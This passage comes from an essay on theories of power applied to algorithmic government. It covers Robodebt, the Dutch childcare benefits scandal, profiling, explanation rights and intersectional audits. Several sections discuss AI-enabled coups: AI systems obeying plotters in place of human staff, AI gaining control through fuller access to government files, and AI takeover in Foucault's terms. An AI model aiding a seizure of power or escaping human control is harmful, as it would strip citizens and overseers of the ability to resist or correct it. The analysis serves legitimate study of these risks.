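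5. It demands the other $400 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of $5,200. She actually owes nothing.

Officials had previously treated a mismatch with tax records mainly as a reason to investigate, for instance by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old.

No law allowed the government to raise debts in this way. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against the practice in several cases. The department did not appeal, but it kept using the method, and because the tribunal did not publish his rulings, other recipients could not use them. The government conceded the point in November 2019, when a recipient, Deanna Amato, challenged her debt in the Federal Court.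 By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, an average of roughly A$1,970 each.

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", found that the cabinet had approved it without hearing about the legal warning, and strongly criticised several ministers and senior officials. The government had already refunded the money and agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. After the commission's findings, the claimants went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million.

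Lazar thinks it often matters little whether a system counts as AI. Robodebt supports his view, since its central mistake was to rely on simple division. For Weber, legal authority entitles officials to obedience only within the limits of the law. Yet many people paid Robodebt's unlawful demands, presumably because they assumed the government was right, were afraid of it or could not find their payslips. To the extent that people believed the demands were valid, they had legitimacy in Weber's sense.

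### Do officials defer to algorithmic advice?

Having an official check the software's recommendations is one safeguard, but *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that officials may "rubber stamp" them because they lack the time, context or skills to do anything else. Officials may also follow the recommendations to reduce their own responsibility. Researchers call the tendency to trust or follow computers automation bias.

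*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested this in three Dutch experiments about whether to renew teachers' contracts. Some participants received a prediction from an algorithm and others an equivalent one from a human expert.

- In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, even when other information pointed the other way.
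- The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this. However, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.
- In the third, with 1,345 civil servants, there was again no sign of automation bias, and the effect of stereotypes did not appear either.

The third experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

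These results count against the idea that officials trust a computer just because it is a computer, but they don't show that officials are good at catching its mistakes. The experiment would have found no automation bias even if 60% of participants had followed bad advice from the algorithm, as long as 60% had also followed the same advice from the expert. A caseworker with many files and a deadline may also be less careful than a participant considering a single imaginary teacher. The effect of stereotypes is worrying because it suggests that human checks might correct more mistakes for some groups than for others.

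### What would justify the power?

A researcher could in principle measure legitimacy in Weber's sense with a survey, but the result would not settle whether the power is justified. Lazar proposes three standards for judging that:

- **What the power is for.** Those who hold it must use it for justified ends. He calls this substantive justification.
- **How they use it.** They must stay within set limits, apply public rules consistently, and let people challenge their decisions. He calls this procedural legitimacy.
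- **Who uses it.** They must have the right to do so, which for governing means that the people they govern have authorised them democratically. He calls this proper authority.

Robodebt might have met the standard for the purpose of power, since recovering genuine overpayments is a reasonable aim. It clearly failed the standard for how power is used, because it applied an unlawful rule and made people disprove their debts. It also failed the standard for who may exercise power, because parliament had given officials the job of recovering debts but not the authority to invent this way of creating them.

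Lazar's example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Google and Apple built the Bluetooth system that tracing apps needed to work well on phones. They chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not help health officials tracing contacts by hand. Even if that was the right balance, Lazar thinks democratic health authorities should have made the choice.

He argues that power over others is in tension with freedom, equality and collective self-government even when the results are good. People have reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator just because he is a dictator. Some philosophers disagree and hold that competence alone can give someone the right to exercise power. On their view, we should judge Google and Apple only by whether they chose well.

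### Who is owed an explanation?

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) derives a duty to explain from standards for how power is used and who uses it. A community can set limits on power, or decide who should have it, only if its members can find out what the powerful are doing. So people who govern using software must be able to explain how it reaches decisions and who is responsible for them.

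Lazar imagines a town that chooses 100 litter constables by a secret lottery and keeps no record of who they are. One of them tells you to pick up litter you did not drop. You cannot tell whether he is a constable or a busybody, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority.

A good explanation need not cover every detail of a model. Lazar wants a reasonably competent citizen to be able to find out:

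- which rules the system applied, and what data its developers trained it on;
- whether a person's result would have been different if only her race had been different;
- whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the decision;
- who made the important choices, and who authorised them to do so.

Lazar thinks an explanation of a decision is owed first to the whole political community, though also to the person affected. Most writers think it is owed mainly to that person. In the Robodebt case, explaining one debt might have helped one recipient, while a public explanation of the averaging rule would have shown that the same flaw could affect hundreds of thousands of people.

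A common objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since a patient would choose a drug that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that doctors can test drugs in trials and usually want what their patients want, which is often untrue of governments and the people they govern. A benefits agency could in fact test its fraud predictions by investigating a random sample of claimants. But it would learn only how often the predictions were right, and an accurate prediction can still depend on information, such as nationality, that the agency has no right to use.

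European law gives the right to an explanation mainly to individuals. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A firm that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person affected can see.

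The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affected someone. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. However, the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a new law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as welfare and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

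### Could a ruler do without staff?

Ruling many people normally requires a staff who will reliably carry out orders. Weber pointed out that a ruler may not need the public to believe in his legitimacy if the public is helpless and his staff share his interests, as the Praetorian Guard did with some Roman emperors. But the ruler still has to keep his staff loyal, and Weber thought self-interest alone was an unstable basis for this. A rival could offer the guards more money, for instance.

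AI systems could remove the need for loyal staff, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in their report on AI-enabled coups. This matters most if human staff stop coups, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Weber expected officials to keep working much as before if a violent revolution or an enemy occupation changed who ruled them. In a passage that Hummel quotes, he also suggested that coups would replace revolutions. In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups, of which 227 succeeded. In about half of the attempts, then, too few people refused to cooperate, or they refused too late.

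But refusing to cooperate can work. In March 1920, three months before Weber died, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Many civil servants would not work for him, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up within five days.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) helps to explain why some coups succeed and others fail. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so they back whichever side they expect the others to back. Plotters can therefore win by capturing a radio station and sounding as if they have already won. On this account, many soldiers who don't join a coup are waiting to see what everyone else does rather than refusing on principle.

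An AI system built to obey coup plotters would do so whether or not they seemed to be winning. If about half of all coup attempts already succeed, AI could at most double the success rate. The bigger danger may be that, with AI, people would attempt coups they would now consider hopeless, especially in established democracies.

A ruler with an AI staff would still need people to run the power stations and repair the data centres, at least until machines could do that too. Developers could also build AI systems that, like Weber's ideal official, obey an order only if the person giving it has the legal authority to do so. A president planning a coup would then need control over the people who could change the software. A caseworker's discretion to refuse would have passed to the system's designers, as her discretion over student grants did.

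Weber's remark about ministers and their officials suggests a less visible route to AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control because they can draw on the files more fully than anyone else in government.

### Harm under accepted rules

If the Australian parliament had legalised income averaging and most people had thought it reasonable, the worker in the example would still have had to pay $5,200, but lawfully. Weber's account of legal authority gives no reason to object, because officials would be applying a valid law that the public accepted. He meant the account to be neutral, since he thought sociologists should abstain from value judgements. With Lazar's question about what power is for, someone could at least ask whether the rule was fair to the worker.

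The rule would also look impartial because it would average everyone's income the same way. People with steady jobs would lose nothing, while seasonal and casual workers could lose thousands of dollars. Weber partly saw this problem. He noted that markets also operate "without regard for persons", so a bureaucracy that ignores social rank can leave people's fortunes dependent on their economic position. But this does not explain why a burden might fall mainly on people of a particular race or nationality.

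Dutch administrative courts accepted for years that the tax authority could reclaim a whole year's childcare benefit over a small error, and changed their position only in October 2019. Until then, many of the officials who sent out ruinous bills were following the law as the courts understood it.

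## Foucault: power that works through classification and surveillance

The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984) thought that modern institutions exercise much of their power by watching people, keeping records on them and sorting them into types, rather than through the commands and obedience that Weber mainly studied. A school that puts a seven-year-old in the bottom reading group affects what she reads, how teachers speak to her and what her parents expect, though nobody has ordered her to do anything.

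In *The Subject and Power*, Foucault (1982) described power as action that affects what other people might do. Power exists only while people exercise it, so nobody can own or store it. He also thought that power and knowledge produce each other. For example, psychiatrists could confine people because they were experts on madness, and they became experts partly by studying the people they had confined.

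Foucault's most distinctive claim is that power helps form the people it acts on. The girl may come to think of herself as a bad reader and give up on books. Lukes asks whether power has distorted what people would otherwise want, but Foucault doubted that people have any wants that power didn't help form.

### Sovereign power, discipline, biopower and governmentality

Sovereign power works through law and force, and its ultimate weapon is killing. Foucault opened *Discipline and Punish* (1975) with the execution of Robert-François Damiens, whom the French authorities publicly tortured and dismembered in 1757 for trying to kill the king. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) summarises his argument that such displays could backfire by turning the criminal into a sympathetic victim.

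Discipline trains individuals by observing and correcting them. Foucault's best-known example is the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. A guard in a central tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners cannot see him. Since he might be looking at any moment, they behave as if he always is. The prison would therefore work much the same with nobody in the tower.

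Schools, hospitals and armies discipline people by similar means. They set a norm, such as the reading level of an average seven-year-old. An examination then measures how far each child is from that norm, and the result goes into a file, which makes the child a "case" that teachers can compare with others. Discipline also makes people more capable. *Bodies and power, revisited* quotes Foucault's remark that a body becomes useful only if it is "both a productive body and a subjected body". A soldier who has drilled for a year is both a better fighter and more obedient.

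Biopower is power exercised by managing the life and health of a population. When eighteenth-century doctors and officials debated inoculation against smallpox, they compared the death rate among inoculated people with the rate among people who caught the disease naturally. They could recommend inoculation for everyone while knowing it would kill some people. Foucault sometimes used "biopower" to cover discipline as well.

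Governmentality is Foucault's word for ways of steering people's conduct, often by arranging their circumstances so that their own choices produce the result the government wants. French officials who feared a famine used to cap the price of grain and forbid hoarding. In the 1760s reformers let the price rise instead, expecting merchants to bring in more grain for profit. Foucault called such arrangements apparatuses of security.

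### Algorithmic governmentality in three stages

Two Belgian scholars, Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns, extended this last idea to data and algorithms. Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*, use the term "algorithmic governmentality" for the automated collection and analysis of huge amounts of data in order to model, anticipate and influence what people might do. They divide it into three stages, which in practice run together. A hypothetical lender that offers small loans through a phone app could go through them like this:

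1. **Collecting data.** The app records when people charge their phones, how late they are awake and how often they change address. Most of this seems too trivial to hide, and at first nobody knows what it will be useful for.
2. **Finding correlations.** Software searches the records of 100,000 past borrowers. It finds that 12% of those who often let their battery run flat failed to repay, compared with 6% of the others. Nobody had suspected a link, and nobody knows the reason for it.
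3. **Acting in advance.** Ines often lets her battery run flat. The lender does not refuse her a loan. It just never shows her the offer, so she doesn't apply.

Of every 100 people with Ines's habit, 88 would have repaid. If the lender had turned her down, she could have asked why, and European law might have entitled her to an answer. But she doesn't know there was anything to ask about.

Acting in advance can also mean prompting someone to act quickly. Rouvroy and Berns describe a traveller who looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa for €180, checks some other websites, and returns half an hour later to find that it costs €230. The airline's software has classed her as a "captive traveller" who needs the ticket, and the higher price alarms her into buying before it rises again. On another computer, the price is still €180. Rouvroy and Berns offer this as an illustration of what profiling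 can do, not as a documented case.

Rouvroy and Berns think such systems are hard to discredit, because every mistake becomes new data for refining the profiles. That is true of some systems, such as a film recommender that records which films people stop watching. But the lender will never find out that Ines would have repaid, because it never lent her anything. Its mistakes about people like her could persist for years without anybody noticing.

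### Governing people without addressing them

A bank manager fifty years ago would have disciplined Ines. He would have called her in, examined her accounts, compared her with his idea of a thrifty customer and told her how to improve. She might have argued with him, or come to think of herself as careless with money. The app's lender does not need her to understand or believe anything. In Rouvroy and Berns's more general account, algorithmic governmentality uses pieces of data that each capture only part of a person, and profiles that cover many people. No one ever asks the person to account for herself.

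In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy (2013) also contrasts profiling with law. People can break a legal ban and take the consequences, while profiling is meant to make the unwanted act impossible. Someone without a train ticket can board and risk a fine if there are only inspectors, but can't board if a gate stays shut. She thinks people lose something valuable when they can't disobey, because a trial or an appeal lets them explain their reasons and challenge the rule itself.

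Rouvroy says the validity of the predictions is not crucial to her argument. This makes sense for her purpose, since even a perfectly accurate profile would leave Ines with nobody to argue with. But it leaves out much of what people object to. If 88 of the 100 people like Ines would have repaid, the lender was wrong about most of them, and they have good reason to complain whether or not anyone asked for their side.

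The philosopher Gilles Deleuze had described a similar change in his short 1990 essay *Postscript on the Societies of Control*. He argued that discipline works in enclosed places that people pass through one after another, such as the school, the barracks and the factory, while control is continuous and follows people everywhere. He borrowed from his collaborator Félix Guattari the image of a city where each resident has an electronic card that opens barriers but may not work on a particular day or between certain hours. For Deleuze, the computer that tracks everyone matters more than the barriers. He called the people in such a system "dividuals" because the system handles them as separable bits of data. Unlike Ines, the cardholder at least knows when a barrier has stayed shut.

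### Do people ignore, accept or game their scores?

People who think somebody is watching them tend to behave more cautiously, as the prisoners in the panopticon do. Rouvroy makes the testable claim that profiling should reduce this effect, because people cannot adapt to a standard they cannot see.

Some evidence fits her view. For *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015), Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 did not know an algorithm chose which posts they saw. Some had assumed that friends whose posts were missing had decided to exclude them, so the algorithm had affected their friendships without their knowing.

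However, people can react strongly to surveillance they can't see once they hear about it. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney also tracked other groups of Wikipedia articles to check whether readership had fallen across the site. Other events at the time could still have contributed to the fall in readership of the terrorism-related articles.

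Some people also come to see themselves as a profile describes them. In experiments reported in *An Audience of One*, by Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek (2016), people who believed that their browsing had triggered an ad for an environmentally friendly product afterwards considered themselves greener. The effect depended on the implied label being at least roughly right. *The Discipline of Rankings*, by Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland (2009), uses Foucault's ideas to study how American law schools responded to a magazine's rankings. Many administrators thought the rankings were flawed but still judged their own schools by them. Some also gamed them, for instance by giving unemployed graduates temporary jobs to improve the employment figures.

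A score is easiest to game when people know its formula. Colombia used a poverty score to decide which households qualified for welfare. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that after the government gave local officials the formula, a suspiciously large number of households scored just low enough to qualify. This excess was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that politicians were manipulating scores to win votes. Keeping the formula secret prevents some of this but causes other problems. Hatim Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, studied freelancers on an online platform that had made its rating system opaque. Some kept experimenting to find out what would raise their scores, while others limited their activity on the platform for fear of lowering them.

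Rouvroy seems to be right about people who do not know they are being scored, but mostly wrong about people who do. A freelancer who sees her rating fall for no apparent reason may be in much the same position as Bentham's prisoners. Whether people know about the scoring matters for policy, because telling them that a score exists but not how it works could make them anxious without giving them any control over it.

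### Prediction models and language models

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff gives users a more active role than Rouvroy does. In *The Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) argues that today's AI depends on billions of people who supply data, mostly voluntarily, by searching, shopping and chatting. In his account, companies obtain this help in two ways. They exploit poorly paid workers, who label data because they need the money. They also "capture" ordinary users by designing apps that shape their habits and pleasures until sharing data feels natural. Capture makes users what Mühlhoff calls "accomplices", and it is close to Foucault's idea that power forms the people it acts on.

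The data then give companies what Mühlhoff calls prediction power, the capacity to estimate unknown facts about almost anyone. He cites a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski and colleagues, who used Facebook "likes" from about 58,000 volunteers to predict their political views, drug use and sexual orientation. Researchers can then apply such a model to people who never volunteered and who have kept these facts to themselves. Someone's privacy therefore depends on what other people disclose, and a right to control her own data will not protect her. Mühlhoff adds that developers can often train such models on anonymous data, to which data protection law generally does not apply.

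This may seem to contradict Rouvroy, who says that algorithmic governmentality does not form people. She contrasts it with neoliberal government, which encourages people to manage themselves like small businesses. Harkens (2018), in *The ghost in the legal machine*, rejects that contrast. The disagreement is smaller if each side describes a different part of the process. Mühlhoff explains why Ines happily uses a phone that records her habits, while Rouvroy explains what happens when a lender applies the resulting profile to her.

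Language models also make predictions, repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Lund and Teel (2026) argue in *AI Literacy* that the models' answers therefore reflect which kinds of knowledge dominate the training text. A model is likely to describe a herbal remedy as published English-language research does, and to include little of what people who use the remedy have passed on by word of mouth. *Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (2025) makes a similar argument about companies' choices of training data and content moderation, comparing them to the medieval Church's control over acceptable knowledge.

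Lund and Teel examined four programmes for teaching AI literacy, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. They conclude that all four train people to be careful consumers of AI's answers. Lund and Teel would also teach students to question how a system frames a subject and to take part in governing it. For instance, a student who asks a chatbot about rent control would check its facts, but would also ask whose research it drew on and who could change that. Lund and Teel have not tested whether such lessons would give anyone more influence over AI companies, which could still ignore well-taught students.

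*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026) applies Foucault more speculatively, to alignment, the training that makes a model's answers conform to human values. It compares this training to what Foucault called pastoral power, which governs people by caring for them, as a priest looks after a congregation. On this reading, the model is the governed subject, and it cannot resist because training has formed its character. But Foucault held that power relations cannot exist without "points of insubordination", so if resistance really were impossible, alignment would not be a power relation in his sense. The comparison works better when users are the ones governed. Someone who asks an AI assistant every evening how to eat, sleep and handle her boss may let it guide much of her life, and experience this purely as help.

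### If power is everywhere, which power is wrong?

Lund and Teel write that all knowledge systems are selective and that selectivity is always a form of power. If so, leaving astrology out of a medical textbook is an exercise of power, but it is hard to see why anyone should object to it. Foucault's critics made this kind of objection in the 1980s. A hospital that scores patients by urgency and a secret police force that scores citizens by loyalty both watch people, keep files and classify them. Foucault can describe both in detail, but he seems unable to say that only one is wrong.

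Nancy Fraser (1981), in *Foucault on Modern Power*, accepted much of Foucault's account of how power works in everyday life but objected that he called for resistance without giving a reason for it. "Why is struggle preferable to submission?" she asked. Jürgen Habermas (1985), in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity*, accused Foucault of relying on hidden values, since he sided with prisoners and patients but had no theory to justify it. Charles Taylor (1984), in *Foucault on Freedom and Truth*, argued that the idea of power makes sense only if people could be freer without it, and that unmasking power makes sense only if there is a truth to reveal.

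Foucault had several answers. He had written in 1976 that power is everywhere "not because it embraces everything, but because it comes from everywhere", so he was not claiming that relations consist only of power. In 1983 he said his point was "not that everything is bad, but that everything is dangerous". On that view, people can use his studies to decide where to look for trouble, but they have to judge for themselves what they find.

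In a 1984 interview, Foucault distinguished power relations that people can change or reverse from those so fixed that they hardly can. He called the fixed relations "domination", a word Pettit uses differently. He saw nothing wrong with a teacher who knows more than her students telling them what to do, as long as they did not end up under her arbitrary authority. The distinction helps separate the hospital from the secret police. A patient can ask why she has to wait, get a second opinion or leave, while a citizen whom the police have secretly classed as disloyal can do none of these.

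Fraser could fairly reply that Foucault is now relying on the value that people should be able to change the relations they live in. Foucault would also need to say when a fixed relation is acceptable, since few people want the ban on murder to be easy to reverse. But the value is modest, and many people who disagree about justice could accept it.

Another solution is to take the description of power from Foucault and the moral standards from somebody else. Mühlhoff does this openly, putting critique first and moral judgement second. He adds values such as equality and "predictive privacy", the protection of society against companies' power to infer private facts about people. However, he says he wants to persuade sympathetic readers rather than sceptics, so a benefits official who sincerely believes that the fraud score she uses is fair would probably need more argument.

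### How "risky" families became a category

Foucault's approach is most useful for cases like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. By turning past decisions into a risk score, officials and developers created the tax authority's category of "high-risk" families rather than discovering a group that already existed. From then on, civil servants who opened a high-scoring family's file already expected to find something wrong.

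Records made in this way can seem to confirm themselves. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 5% of each group's applications contain an error. Officials check 400 from the first group and 100 from the second at random, and find about 20 errors in the first and 5 in the second. If developers treat every unchecked application as correct, the first group looks four times as risky as the second. This can happen without anyone lying or miscalculating, and checking more of the first group's applications will widen the apparent gap.

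Rouvroy and Berns add a reason why wrong accusations may not trouble the people who run such a system. Fraud detection is a form of screening, which aims to miss as few real cases as possible. Suppose 100 of 10,000 families are cheating, and the software flags 2,000 families, including 95 of the cheaters. The agency may report a 95% success rate, although about 95% of the families it flagged (1,905 of 2,000) are honest.

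The Dutch case fits algorithmic governmentality less well in other ways. Rouvroy and Berns describe profiles that seem to do without familiar social categories, so that a businessman and a cleaner appear to get the same treatment. The Dutch model used citizenship as an input, and officials also selected some families by hand because of their origins. The authority also confronted parents directly, demanding documents, calling them fraudsters and taking their money, rather than acting invisibly on their surroundings. The software selected families without any input from them, but their treatment afterwards was closer to discipline and to the old sovereign power to take things away.

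That mixture fits Foucault's account. In his 1978 lectures, he warned against thinking that discipline had replaced sovereignty, or that government had then replaced discipline. He described the three as a triangle.

### A coup from Foucault's point of view

An AI-enabled coup, in which an identifiable group takes over the state by force or the threat of it, would be a nearly pure case of sovereign power. Foucault never denied that such things happen, but he deliberately focused on other forms of power because he thought political theorists were too preoccupied with kings and laws. His work contains little about how a small group could seize control in a week, or how to stop it. Some of his followers expect AI to weaken the state instead. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that governmentality reduced the relative importance of the state's power to make and enforce law, and that autonomous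 AI could bypass the state in a similar way. Mühlhoff suggests that the largest AI and data companies may be new centres of sovereign power, potentially on a par with states.

Foucault's approach is more useful for understanding what a new ruler would inherit. A government that scores every household for fraud already has the files, the profiles and the staff or software to act on them. A dictator would only have to change what the score measures, from the risk of a wrong claim to the risk of joining a protest. He could then keep opponents apart without arresting many of them, perhaps by delaying their train tickets or hiding their messages from one another.

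Discipline may also have protected people against coups. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* points out that Foucault also saw disciplinary institutions as a limit on the sovereign, a part of his argument that readers often miss. A king who relied on prison governors, headmasters and doctors had to leave many decisions to them, and so lost some central control. If AI systems took over that work and answered to one person, that person could combine the detailed knowledge of a disciplinary society with the central command of an absolute monarch.

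An AI takeover is hard to describe as power in Foucault's terms. He thought that power reaches its limit when it reduces the other side to total impotence, and that a man in chains is under physical constraint, not in a power relation. If AI systems left people unable to resist at all, the power relation between them would have ended by his definition, even though most writers on AI safety would call this the greatest concentration of power in history.

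## The matrix of domination and critical race theory

Foucault described how institutions sort people into types. Scholars of race and gender have asked why the same people so often end up in the types that get the worst treatment. One of the most influential answers, Kimberlé Crenshaw's theory of intersectionality, drew on a lawsuit over layoffs at General Motors.

### Five women and General Motors

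Emma DeGraffenreid first applied to General Motors' assembly plant in St. Louis in 1968. The company hired her in June 1973 after she applied again and laid her off seven months later during a recession. Under its agreement with the union, GM laid off the most recently hired workers first.

That rule took no account of race or sex, but the plant had hired nearly all its Black women recently. DeGraffenreid and four others sued. According to the federal appeals court's ruling in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (8th Cir. 1977), the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970, and 155 by late 1973, 137 of them hired that year. The layoffs of January 1974 removed about a quarter of the plant's 8,561 workers, including every Black woman except the janitor.

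The five women sued on behalf of Black women specifically. In 1976 the trial court said they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It rejected the sex claim partly because GM had employed women for years, though those women were White. The court wanted to merge the race claim with another lawsuit, and it worried that recognising Black women as a group would lead to endless further combinations.

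The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) introduced the term "intersectionality" in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* for what the court had missed. She argued that judges modeled sex discrimination on White women's experience and race discrimination on Black men's, so the law protected Black women only when their experience matched one of the two. She pointed out that the same reasoning would defeat a White man who claimed reverse discrimination. He couldn't prove race discrimination if the employer treated White women well, or sex discrimination if it treated Black men well. Yet she found no court that had rejected a White man's claim on this ground.

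The case is weaker evidence about American law in general. The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept the trial court's reasoning, and it upheld part of the result because the Supreme Court had just ruled in favour of genuine seniority systems. In 1980 another appeal court held that the law did protect Black women as a distinct group. Crenshaw acknowledges that ruling, but thinks even sympathetic judges treated such claims as departures from the norm.

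### Collins's four domains

Crenshaw was a founder of critical race theory, a movement of legal scholars who argue that racism is an ordinary feature of laws and institutions as well as a matter of personal prejudice. In *Black Feminist Thought*, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins extended the idea of intersecting hierarchies from the courtroom to all of society. Her "matrix of domination" is the way race, class, gender, sexuality and nation interlock in a particular place and time. *The Difference That Power Makes* (Collins, 2017) gives the example of Brazil and the United States, which both took part in the slave trade but developed very different racial and class hierarchies.

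She divides any such matrix into four domains of power. The structural domain organises oppression through large institutions, the disciplinary domain manages it through rules and surveillance, the hegemonic domain justifies it, and the interpersonal domain covers what people experience from day to day. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal has elements of all four:

| Domain | What belongs to it | In the Dutch scandal |
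|---|---|---|
| Structural | Laws and large institutions | Parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit over a small error, and poorer families had received more |
| Disciplinary | Bureaucratic rules and surveillance | The risk model raised the scores of people without Dutch citizenship |
| Hegemonic | Ideas that make the treatment seem reasonable | Officials wrote of an "Antillean nest" and treated foreign origins as a sign of fraud |
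| Interpersonal | Everyday encounters | A civil servant called a parent a fraudster and did not answer her questions |

Harm in one domain can make harm in another worse. Suppose the authority wrongly reclaims a year's benefit from 1% of citizens and 3% of non-citizens, and that the bill is €5,000 for a high-income family and €14,400 for a low-income one. The average expected loss is €50 for a high-income citizen. Having a low income alone raises it by €94, and being a non-citizen alone raises it by €100. A low-income non-citizen's expected loss is 3% of €14,400, or €432, compared with the €244 obtained by adding both increases to €50. If the authority removed citizenship from the model and the 3% fell to 1%, the loss would drop to €144, still almost three times the €50 expected for a high-income family.

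The table cannot show which domain mattered most. Collins calls the four domains a heuristic, meaning an aid to investigation, and says they involve no causal claims. *Data Feminism for AI* (2024), which draws on her work, however, lists the matrix of domination among models that explain the causal mechanisms of complex systems of power. Showing that the citizenship factor caused more harm than the repayment rule would require a calculation like the one above, with real figures.

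### How neutral-looking technology can reproduce racial hierarchy

Applying the same rule to everyone may preserve the effects of past discrimination, as GM's layoffs did. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin applies this argument to software in *Race After Technology* (2019). She coined the phrase "the New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce old inequities while people regard them as more objective than the prejudiced officials of the past. The name refers to the Jim Crow laws, which enforced segregation.

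In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented racial bias in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, without using race, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

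Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) concerns what Collins would call the hegemonic domain. In 2011 Noble searched Google for "black girls" and found pornography among the top results. Collins had written that "controlling images", stereotypes such as the sexually available Black woman, make mistreatment seem natural. Noble argues that people trust search results as they would a librarian's advice, although an advertising company produces them. Google chose how to rank pages and later changed the results for this search, though it could reply that its rankings partly reflect what other people link to and click on.

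Developers can also mistake their own needs for everybody's. *Making Power Explicable in AI* (Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh, 2025) describes software that explains its interpretation of a brain scan by colouring the areas that influenced the result. This method works well enough for a photograph of a bee, but neurosurgeons found the coloured scans confusing. One compared them to explaining how a car moves by highlighting parts of the dashboard. The example shows how a supposedly general standard can fail people whom the developers did not have in mind, though it is not evidence of racial hierarchy, since neurosurgeons are not an oppressed group.

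*Data Feminism*, quoted in Ms. Magazine's *"Data Feminism" Presents an Intersectional Feminist Way to Think About Data Science*, uses the term "privilege hazard" for a related problem, which is that people in privileged positions are poorly equipped to notice oppression they have never experienced. This is a reason to hire a wider range of developers, but Collins would not expect that to be enough. She writes that a prison guard may herself be a Black woman, but that her identity matters less than the purpose of the surveillance.

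### Is race a fixed attribute?

An auditor checking whether software is fair to different races usually starts with a spreadsheet column that lists each person's race. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Alex Hanna and colleagues (2020) object that this treats race as a fixed personal attribute, when institutions and the way people treat one another also produce it. How someone identifies, how strangers see her and what an official form records may all differ, and the right measure depends on the harm being studied.

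For example, suppose 100 claimants identify as members of a minority, but officials recognise only 60 as members. Officials investigate 30% of those they recognise and 10% of everyone else. An auditor who uses the officials' perceptions will find a gap of 20 percentage points. One who uses the claimants' own descriptions will find that officials investigated 22 of the 100, a gap of only 12 points. Both calculations are correct, but the second understates how differently officials treat people they recognise as members of the minority.

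The Dutch scandal raises the same difficulty. People from the Dutch Caribbean are Dutch citizens, so an audit comparing citizens with non-citizens would put the families in the "Antillean nest" in the favoured group.

Hanna and colleagues want researchers to explain which aspect of race they are measuring and why, not to abandon racial categories. Rejecting the categories entirely would make auditing impossible, because auditors have to record race in some form.

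### Face recognition from *Gender Shades* to now

*Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), is the best-known intersectional audit of AI. It tested three companies' software for guessing whether a face was male or female on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the faces by skin type because racial categories vary from country to country. The software made these percentages of errors:

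| Company | All faces | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 34.7% |

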